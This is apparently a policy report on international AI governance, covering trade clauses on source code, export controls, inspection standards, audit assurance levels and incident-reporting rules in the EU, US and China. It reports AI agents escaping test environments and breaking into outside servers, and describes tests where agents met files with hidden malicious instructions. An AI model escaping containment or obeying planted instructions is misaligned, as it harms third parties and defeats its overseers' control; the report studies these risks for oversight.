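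The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore took effect on 1 February 2026 (The Online Citizen, *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade*, 2026). On 10 June the EU signed another with South Korea, which bars mandatory source-code transfers and awaits ratification (MLex, *EU and South Korea sign digital trade agreement*, 2026). Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, objects that the exceptions in the EU–India text are narrow and mostly reactive, and may leave Indian regulators without the power to audit algorithms before something goes wrong. ERIA's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, however, describes a general trend in Asia from blanket bans towards clauses with regulatory exceptions.

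The EU and the United States have no binding source-code clause with each other, so the AI Office's inspections of American developers don't conflict with one. Such clauses matter more to countries such as Canada, Mexico and Indonesia, and to Japan, whose 2019 agreement with the United States largely copies the USMCA's wording.

### Routine access before release

Canada might one day pass a law barring companies from releasing a frontier model there until a Canadian regulator has spent a month examining its code and weights. Would the USMCA allow this if an American developer objected?

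The law makes access a condition of distribution, which Article 19.16 forbids for source code. But the article protects only the code of software that the company distributes or that its products contain, including the programs that run the model and filter its answers. The developer does not distribute its training code, so on a literal reading Canada could demand it, though the developer would say that this defeats the article's purpose.

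It is also unclear whether the USMCA's source code clause covers model weights. The agreement doesn't define source code, and programmers don't write weights. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". That might describe a trained network, but the clause covers only algorithms expressed in source code. Irion argues that the ordinary meaning of source code is broad and doesn't clearly exclude machine-generated algorithms. This argument is convincing for a program that a machine writes in a programming language, but weak for a file of numbers. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* mentions a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review, which suggests that trade specialists don't consider the matter settled.

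Where the ban applies, Canada would need the exception for a "specific" inspection or examination. It helps Canada that neither "inspection" nor "examination" implies suspicion of wrongdoing, and that the regulator would examine one named model at a time. But every frontier model would get the same treatment, regardless of what was known about it. If an examination were specific just because it concerned a particular product, a government could demand the code of every product before sale, and the first paragraph of the article would forbid almost nothing. Treaty interpreters try to avoid such readings, so the exception probably doesn't cover routine access before release. It would cover an investigation that the regulator opened because a model had helped someone break into a Canadian bank, and perhaps one that it opened because an unreleased model had given alarming answers in a black-box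 test.

Canada could still invoke the exceptions that apply to the whole agreement. Irion explains that a government usually meets the test for security more easily than the test for other public interests, where it has to prove its case. Checking whether a model helps with biological weapons looks like a security measure, unlike checking for bias in hiring. The clause is therefore a weaker obstacle to the inspections that matter most for frontier AI than to ordinary consumer protection.

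The outcome would be different under the other two agreements:

| | USMCA | CPTPP | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose code does the ban protect? | Any software's, and algorithms expressed in it | Mass-market software's, except in critical infrastructure | Any software's |
| May a regulator demand it before release? | Probably only in a specific case | No express exception | Yes, to enforce laws with a legitimate aim |
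| May a private body examine it? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, if a public authority delegates the power |

### Do the exceptions suffice?

Irion mainly criticises exceptions like the USMCA's for covering only case-by-case enforcement after the fact. A law that required certification or independent audits before sale would breach the agreement unless a general exception applied. The exceptions also cover only public authorities, not academics or journalists. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) raised similar concerns about pre-market auditing in Britain and proposed removing or revising the clause.

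Defenders reply that regulators have all the access they need. The Internet Association, a lobby group for technology companies, wrote in *USMCA Supercharging Digital Trade for American Businesses and Workers* that the agreement protects code without inhibiting regulators. Irion's own example of a successful code review gives them some support. American academics found the code Volkswagen used to cheat on diesel emissions tests as part of an official investigation, which the USMCA's exception would allow. But by then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years. A regulator who needs a reason to inspect code will usually find this kind of cheating late, because the software works properly during tests.

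On routine checks before release, Irion's argument is stronger for the USMCA, but the defenders' argument is stronger for newer European texts. The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) with Singapore allows regulators to demand code "either prior to or following" its sale, and treats safe and trustworthy AI as a legitimate aim. The digital-rights network EDRi (2025) nonetheless warned that bans on demanding source code could severely limit audits of AI systems despite the exceptions. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* reports that the European Parliament approved the agreement in November 2025 and rejected a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice about its legality. EDRi's fear seems exaggerated for public authorities but fair for independent researchers, whom the exception doesn't mention.

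Irion goes too far when she argues that, because programmers write application programming interfaces in source code, the clauses cover these too. Other programs use these interfaces to send a model inputs and receive its outputs, and a tester who sends questions through one never sees its code. A government that demanded only black-box access would have a good answer to her objection.

Trade clauses can affect a law before any dispute arises. On 9 April 2021, twelve days before the Commission proposed the AI Act, its trade department asked colleagues to narrow the draft's provision on source code. According to Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, it wanted them to drop a reference to "full" access and allow access only for assessments of high-risk systems. A smaller country, with fewer trade lawyers and more to lose from tariffs, might drop such a provision entirely.

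The simplest remedy is to copy the Singapore wording, which still bans forcing companies to hand over code to benefit a local competitor. The USMCA governments could do this in a side letter that also mentions model weights.

### Export control and classification

Export controls limit what a company may tell foreigners. Under American rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in California. The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the same way. The rules generally exempt information that its owner publishes. A developer could therefore be free to describe a flaw on its website but need a licence to describe it confidentially to a foreign safety institute, even though telling the institute confidentially would be more cautious. A standing licence for named public testing bodies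 would solve this problem, although the government could withdraw it.

Classification restricts what officials and others with security clearances can disclose, and can even stop a government tester from telling a developer about problems in the developer's own model. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear-weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, including a private person. A tester who gets a model to produce a working design detail may be unable to show the transcript to the engineers who need to fix the problem. The usual remedy is to give clearances to some of the company's engineers and outside evaluators, and to write an unclassified summary for everyone else.

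Security clearances are much less useful across borders. Governments mostly vet their own citizens and share nuclear secrets only under special agreements, such as the 1958 one between Britain and the United States. An American agency is unlikely to clear a Chinese inspector. Rival governments would need methods that let inspectors answer their questions without learning the secrets, as discussed in "Inspecting and verifying without full disclosure".

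### Competition law and fear of lawsuits

Competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrict competition, and it can treat an exchange of sensitive commercial information as a step towards one. A developer that warns its rivals about a prompt that defeats safeguards reveals nothing commercially sensitive. If it adds that its next model has dangerous hacking skills and will not be released until March, rivals can use that date to time their own launches. Amodei's proposal that companies agree on common limits would be even harder to defend, because competitors who jointly slow their products are restricting competition, however good their motive.

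The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, under which they share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or planning for incidents. The Forum says that it designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, and that the arrangement has led to concrete safety improvements, though the brief gives no examples of these improvements.

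A contract between companies can't bind a competition authority, so a firmer solution is a safe harbour, a law that protects people who disclose under stated conditions. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information on cyber threats from antitrust claims and some lawsuits. But Congress had given the act an expiry date, and it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it. Companies are unlikely to share much information if their legal protection may not last.

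The Forum also reports that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear penalties, competitive loss or legal liability. Liability is a serious deterrent because a victim could use a dated safety warning to prove what the company knew and when. As a hypothetical example, suppose one of six companies finds a way around its safeguards that also works on the other five's models. A warning would save each of the others $2 million, or $10 million in all, but it would raise the sender's chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit by one percentage point, an expected cost of $5 million. A company that considered only its own costs would stay silent, even though the group would gain from the warning.

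Under American law, victims of an air crash may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company's warning from being used as evidence against it, but the company could still be sued over the conduct the warning describes. A broader safe harbour would be a mistake, because a company could escape the consequences of its worst behaviour by reporting it first. The Forum's members would benefit from generous protection, so governments should treat their views on how much protection they need with some caution.

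The Forum adds that sharing information voluntarily should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. This is reasonable for near misses, but for serious incidents, telling a rival first should not make it easier to avoid telling a regulator.

Safe harbours also apply only in the jurisdiction that grants them. An American statute can keep a warning out of American courts, but not Brazilian ones. Even Article 78 leaves in place any duty to provide information under the criminal law of EU member states. A company that wanted to warn ten governments about the same flaw would need separate legal protection from each.

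## Why there is no agreed standard for inspecting AI models

Even when the law allows one government to examine another country's model, the two countries have no agreed way to do it. Honest and competent testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same model because of a small difference in method.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose two governments have agreed to restrict any model that can complete more than half of a set of simulated break-ins. A model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at each one. The first government's tester allows one attempt per break-in and reports that the model completed 10 percent. The second government's tester allows ten and counts a break-in as completed if any attempt works. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the second tester reports 65 percent. The same model is well within the limit on the first test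 and well over it on the second.

The two testers answered different questions, and the agreement didn't specify which one to answer, so neither made a mistake. The second tester would have reported 47 percent with six attempts and 52 percent with seven.

The number of attempts a model should get at a test task depends on who might misuse it. A burglar whose first mistake sets off an alarm gets one attempt. Someone who wants a program that exploits a flaw in common software can try each of the model's answers on his own computer, so a 10 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a near certainty after a hundred attempts. Someone following a recipe for a pathogen is closer to the burglar, because he might need weeks in a laboratory to learn that the recipe was wrong. The Canadian AI Safety Institute draws a similar distinction in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* and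 wants evaluators to state which kind of use they had in mind. Two governments that want to reach the same verdict on a model therefore have to agree on who might misuse it as well as on the test.

A government also can't work out the second tester's result from the first's. The figure of 65 percent assumes that every break-in is equally hard for the model. If the model always completes a tenth of them and never completes the others, ten attempts still give 10 percent. If it has a one-in-five chance on half of them and no chance on the rest, the average is still 10 percent, but ten attempts give 45 percent, which is under the limit. A government that has only the first tester's average knows that the other figure is between 10 and 65 percent. To narrow that range, it needs the result of every attempt at every task.

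Sampling error adds another ambiguity. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. If the limit is 80 percent, the model's estimated score is above it but its true score may well be below, so an agreement also has to specify how much uncertainty exempts a model from a restriction.

### What a standard has to fix

An inspection standard has seven parts, which can be illustrated with the company that claims its model gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon.

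1. *The object.* Inspectors might examine the model, the product that the public uses, filters included, or the company's whole way of handling the risk.
2. *The level of access*, from typing in questions to examining the weights.
3. *The test method.* This covers the tasks, the tools and computing budget the model gets, the number of attempts, and who marks the answers.
4. *The threshold.* Someone has to decide how much help is "significant".
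5. *The assessor.* A biologist may be no good at getting answers out of a model, and an assessor whom the company can dismiss may be too polite.
6. *The form of the report.* A reader in another country should be able to tell what the assessor did.
7. *Confidentiality.* The transcripts may be too dangerous to publish, so the rule has to say who sees which version.

### What the existing texts leave open

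ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage AI. A company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets the standard, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. The certificate shows that the company has a procedure for testing its systems, but not what the tests found.

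The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's newer draft, AI 800-2, is closer to what a tester needs, but it covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer scores, and NIST describes its contents as preliminary best practices. ExecutiveGov reported that consistent standards for valid and reproducible results are still at an early stage.

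The European Union has gone furthest towards standards with legal force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The work ran so late that in October 2025 they decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that had passed public consultation, and to deal with any comments in the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the decision as exceptional and temporary.

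The first standard to support the AI Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May 2026 the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still at the consultation stage. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. Legislators cited the delay in standards as one reason for the European Union's *Regulation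 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems.

None of this applies to frontier models. The Act lets the Commission request standards for general-purpose models too, but the Commission is waiting to see how the existing code of practice works before doing so, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The nearest thing to a European standard for frontier models is therefore the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025.

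| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation's management of AI risk | The most capable models and the developer's safety framework |
| Access | Documents, records and staff | Not specified | Enough for a proper evaluation |
| Test method | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | The developer chooses, subject to quality criteria |
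| Threshold | The organisation sets it | The organisation sets it | The developer sets it |
| Assessor | A certification body | Internal experts or outsiders | Qualified outsiders, with exceptions |
| Report | A certificate | No set form | A report to the EU AI Office with prescribed contents |
| Confidentiality | The certifier's duty to its client | Not addressed | Article 78 of the AI Act |

EN 18286 has more legal weight than ISO/IEC 42001 but much the same gaps. The code's quality criteria are an advance because they require evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. But both testers who ran the simulated break-ins could meet these criteria. All of these texts let the company choose the method and the threshold, on which the testers' verdicts depended.

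### What happened when governments tested together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has come closest to developing a common testing method. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. By July 2025 the network had run three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn how to test models and secondarily to compare them.

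*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which involved every member except the United States. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then judged the same answers.

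The judge model and the human judges disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. The judge model often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The judge model accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human judge rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan.

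Differences between human and model judges matter for any international agreement that sets a threshold. If all the disagreements in Japanese went the same way, replacing the human judges with a model judge would move a score by almost 19 points, while the two tested models' average scores were only about 11 points apart. National context also affected the verdicts. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers in a Canadian setting, where some prompts written to test malicious use no longer tested it.

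The third exercise tested agents, which use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two agents in nine languages. On average, one agent passed 46 percent of the tasks and the other 23 percent. These scores are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by being unsafe, too cautious or unable to use its tools. In some tasks, the agent received an innocent request with a file that contained a hidden malicious instruction, and it failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the request. In others, it failed if it could not get its tools to work.

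Judge models were less reliable here than in the second exercise. One disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. When an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans scored it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judge models scored it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

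In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models through 119 hacking tasks, varying one setting at a time. The choice of task set had the largest effect on success. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, significantly reduced one model's success rate but made no difference to the other's. A treaty that specified the task set but not the temperature would leave room for dispute.

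The network published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It sensibly advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. It also says they should score every model by the same rules but may prompt each one differently, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. The guidance warns that the number of attempts affects results, but it only asks evaluators to document the number they chose and doesn't recommend one.

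The guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can score. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies that compare what people can do with and without a model's help. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Checking a limit on simulated break-ins would require tests of agents, and checking a limit on help with biological weapons would require the studies of people. The network intends to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

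UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five questions that members also left open in February 2026. Three concern parts of an inspection standard: how to test whole systems as well as models (members agree that systems need testing), how flexible report templates should be, and what evaluators should keep confidential. The ten member governments are mostly on good terms, and by then they had agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. That agreement is a useful start, but it still allows two members to report results as different as 10 percent and 65 percent.

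### Grading how far to trust an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) addresses access and assessors. It calls for outside auditors to examine whole companies, because an audit can be right about the model it examined and wrong about the company. For example, a company may guard its public model well but give an internal model wider permissions, or secure its website but leave its weights easy to steal. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

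| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal model data, decision records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
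| AAL-3 | Years | The inside of every model, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced visits by separate teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the leading ones. In January it estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. On this scale, METR's arrangement inside Anthropic falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic does not give METR access to model architecture or legally privileged material.

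Inspections between rival governments would need AAL-4, because auditors at the lower levels mostly look for mistakes and cut corners, whereas a state could spend billions on deliberate cheating. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest it for checking cooperation between the United States and China, but they describe it as infeasible at present.

The rules on independence are the most detailed part of the proposal. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also have to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, or before auditing a company they had worked for. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would pay for the audit. If a company refused access without justification, auditors would assume the worst. A new body would oversee the auditors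 and could withdraw their accreditation.

Several of the authors work for organisations that assess models or audit companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit if governments adopted the plan. A bigger limitation is that the levels describe how thorough an audit is but don't set a limit on acceptable danger. Auditors would choose their own methods and judge companies against existing policies, laws and industry practice, so two auditors at AAL-2 could still disagree over the simulated break-ins. The levels would still help a foreign ministry, which would know from an AAL-1 label that the auditors had taken much of the company's account on trust.

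### Accepting another country's tests

If governments agreed on a standard, they could accept each other's test results or certificates instead of repeating the work. An agreement to do this is called mutual recognition, and chemical safety provides an example. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. Several non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have since joined it.

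Suppose a German company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan. A German laboratory tests whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria, following an OECD test guideline that specifies the bacterial strains, the range of doses and the number of repetitions. The laboratory also follows the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which require a written plan before the study starts, a named person in charge, and records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct the study. German officials inspect the laboratory. Japan then has to accept the data and can't require the study to be repeated in Japan. But it doesn't have to accept Germany's conclusion, and can ban the pesticide based on the same data.

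That last feature suits AI well. The two governments in the break-in example could accept each other's data while keeping different thresholds, as long as the data included every attempt.

Laboratory inspections exist because regulators could not simply trust laboratories' results. In the 1970s, American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest contract laboratories, had been falsifying safety studies. The first American rules on good laboratory practice followed in 1978.

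AI lacks several things that the chemical system depends on. It has no equivalent of the test guidelines, since the network's guidance offers advice on running tests and prescribes none. No government regularly inspects the organisations that evaluate models. ("Who would carry out international inspection" discusses a related idea, the certification of whole states.)

An AI model is also less stable than a pesticide, which is the same molecule wherever it is tested. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Brundage and colleagues add that a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even if the model stays the same. A certificate would have to identify the exact weights and settings that the tester used, and lapse when the developer changed them.

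Finally, the OECD can publish its test guidelines without making the tests less reliable, because publication does not change how a chemical behaves. When an evaluator publishes its questions for AI models, they can end up in the training data of later models. ISED therefore recommends holding back a large share of each test set, and suggests the network's members as suitable keepers. That would work among allies. A rival state would have to accept results from questions it had never seen, or be trusted with questions that its own developers would want.

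Mutual recognition would save AI developers less money than it saves chemical makers. If ten governments each required an AAL-1 audit, the audits would cost a developer between $3 million and $6 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on training. In the weeks before a release, the time of the few people who can do this work is scarcer than money. Mutual recognition would mainly benefit countries without their own access to models, like the country of ten million people that could not test Claude Mythos. Such a country could use British data to make its own decisions, if Britain were free to share it.

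However, repeating a test catches errors. Suppose each testing institute has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability. Countries that all rely on one institute share that risk, but three institutes testing independently would all miss the ability less than one time in a hundred. Institutes that use the same method will tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit is smaller and shrinks as methods converge. A sensible AI version of the chemical system would keep two or three independent tests of the most dangerous abilities and drop the other repeats.

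### Would early standards freeze poor methods?

Many people in the field are reluctant to standardise anything yet, with good reason. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that turning research into official standards is necessary but difficult because AI changes so fast. For example, the cyber tests in the third joint exercise gave models a baseline budget of 2.5 million tokens. By May 2026 the same limit was making the newest models look weaker than they were, as the AI Security Institute acknowledged about its own tests. If governments had written that baseline into a treaty in 2025, inspectors would have had to use tests that underestimated the newest models' capabilities.

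Chemical testing shows the risk that an agreed standard will stay in place after a better one is available. In 1981 the OECD adopted a guideline for finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a group of animals. It approved a gentler and less wasteful alternative in 1992 but did not delete the old test until 2002.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that having many overlapping bodies produces natural experiments in governance, some of which will succeed, and that consolidating these bodies now would be premature. This is persuasive for institutions but weaker for testing, because nobody can learn from experiments whose results can't be compared.

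Governments could agree on standards for process before they agree on which tests are good. They could require now that every evaluation state the exact model and settings, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the result of each attempt, who or what marked the answers, and the margin of error. These details would let the two testers in the break-in example see at once why they disagreed, and let either government recalculate the other's result against its own threshold. Good Laboratory Practice works this way. It doesn't settle whether tests on bacteria are a good guide to cancer risk, so the OECD can replace a test without rewriting the rules for laboratories.

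One weakness in the reply is that "process standard" covers two different things. EN 18286 requires a company to have procedures, but a company with excellent procedures may still run poor tests. The other kind of standard requires an evaluator to disclose what it did, which is more useful to a foreign government because it can then see whether the tests were poor. ISED cautions that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or hold back better methods, so disclosure rules need some flexibility. But a list of facts that evaluators must always include, with room to add others, seems unlikely to do much harm.

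Methods and thresholds could follow, with expiry dates. How long they stayed valid would vary by subject, and for hacking the period would have to be short. UK AISI estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they roughly tripled in the eight months or so that EN 18286 took to get from consultation to adoption, on a timetable that CEN and CENELEC considered accelerated.

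## What developers must tell governments in Europe, the United States and China

Governments can require developers to report to them without first agreeing with anyone on how to test a model, and the EU, China and a few American states already do.

A hypothetical incident makes the rules in Europe, the United States and China easier to compare. A developer in California is testing an unreleased agent when it breaks out of its test environment, gets into the servers of a logistics company in Rotterdam and copies some files. Nobody is harmed. Something similar happened to OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Whom does the developer have to tell, and by when?

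The United States takes up two columns below because California has a reporting duty and the federal government does not.

| | EU | US federal government | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers report? | Very large training runs; serious incidents; a file on the model, if asked | Nothing specific to AI | A safety framework; a report on each new model; critical safety incidents; risks from internal use | Algorithms and a safety assessment, for services open to the public; larger cyber incidents of any kind |
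| When? | Two weeks for training runs; "without undue delay" for incidents | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release | 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Before launch; within hours for cyber incidents |
| To whom? | The EU AI Office | CAISI, by agreement | The state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Is there a power to look inside? | Yes, up to the access that staff have | Only by agreement | No | Yes, for services open to the public |
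| What may go abroad? | Confidential details, to regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | Whatever contracts, export controls and classification allow | Anonymous yearly totals | No provision for sharing |

### Europe: a file on request and a right to look

The AI Act classifies models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually know the size of a training run before it begins, so the Commission can learn of a model before it is trained.

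*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep a file on how they trained and tested each model and what the evaluations found. They have to hand it over only if an authority asks for it. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this file unless the model carries systemic risk.

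Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The copying of a few files in Rotterdam may not meet this definition. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more demanding. It gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. On a natural reading, the copying is a serious cybersecurity breach, so our developer would have five days to report it.

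Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, as long as it states its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking any rule.

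Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, specifies that the Commission may also demand the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to change the system's state during a test, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the test questions aren't used to train the next model. It can appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an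 apparent infringement.

The EU has a legal right to the deep access that foreign testers elsewhere have to negotiate for, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

### The first requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve. The Commission began making formal requests in August 2026, within a month of its enforcement powers taking effect.

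Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the day as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and so had a close view of the process, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

Accounts also differ on the number of requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commission vice-president Virkkunen said that questions on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about twenty. Together these roughly match the total of more than 30 that The New Indian Express reported in October. Mondaq gives "more than 30" for the copyright group alone, but that figure is probably the total for both groups.

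The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead. Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a general-purpose model, but risks a fine if it answers falsely. Under Article 91, developers of general-purpose models have no such option and risk the Act's full fine if they ignore a request.

The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, so the requests were a way to set standards as well as collect facts.

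By then the Commission already knew about the escapes. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the public heard of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies did so before the Commission could fine anyone for not reporting, which is a point in favour of the informal approach. But according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin, the documents the two companies then volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. It sent formal requests in October.

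The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, about six weeks after Euronews broke the story. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Reports that the EU "is investigating" the two companies are therefore correct in the ordinary sense, but no formal case was open.

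### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers who think the EU AI Act doesn't cover models before they reach the market can cite its text. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before that point, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before then. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also think the current rules don't cover the testing phase, and complain that this leaves Europeans unprotected.

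The Commission disagrees, though its officials have explained its position differently. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a more cautious statement from another official, who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On either view, our developer's agent probably comes under the Act when it reaches Rotterdam.

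The most obvious support for this in the Act is the last sentence of Article 2(8), but it seems weak. That sentence keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act's scope. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an agent that escapes is not following anyone's test plan.

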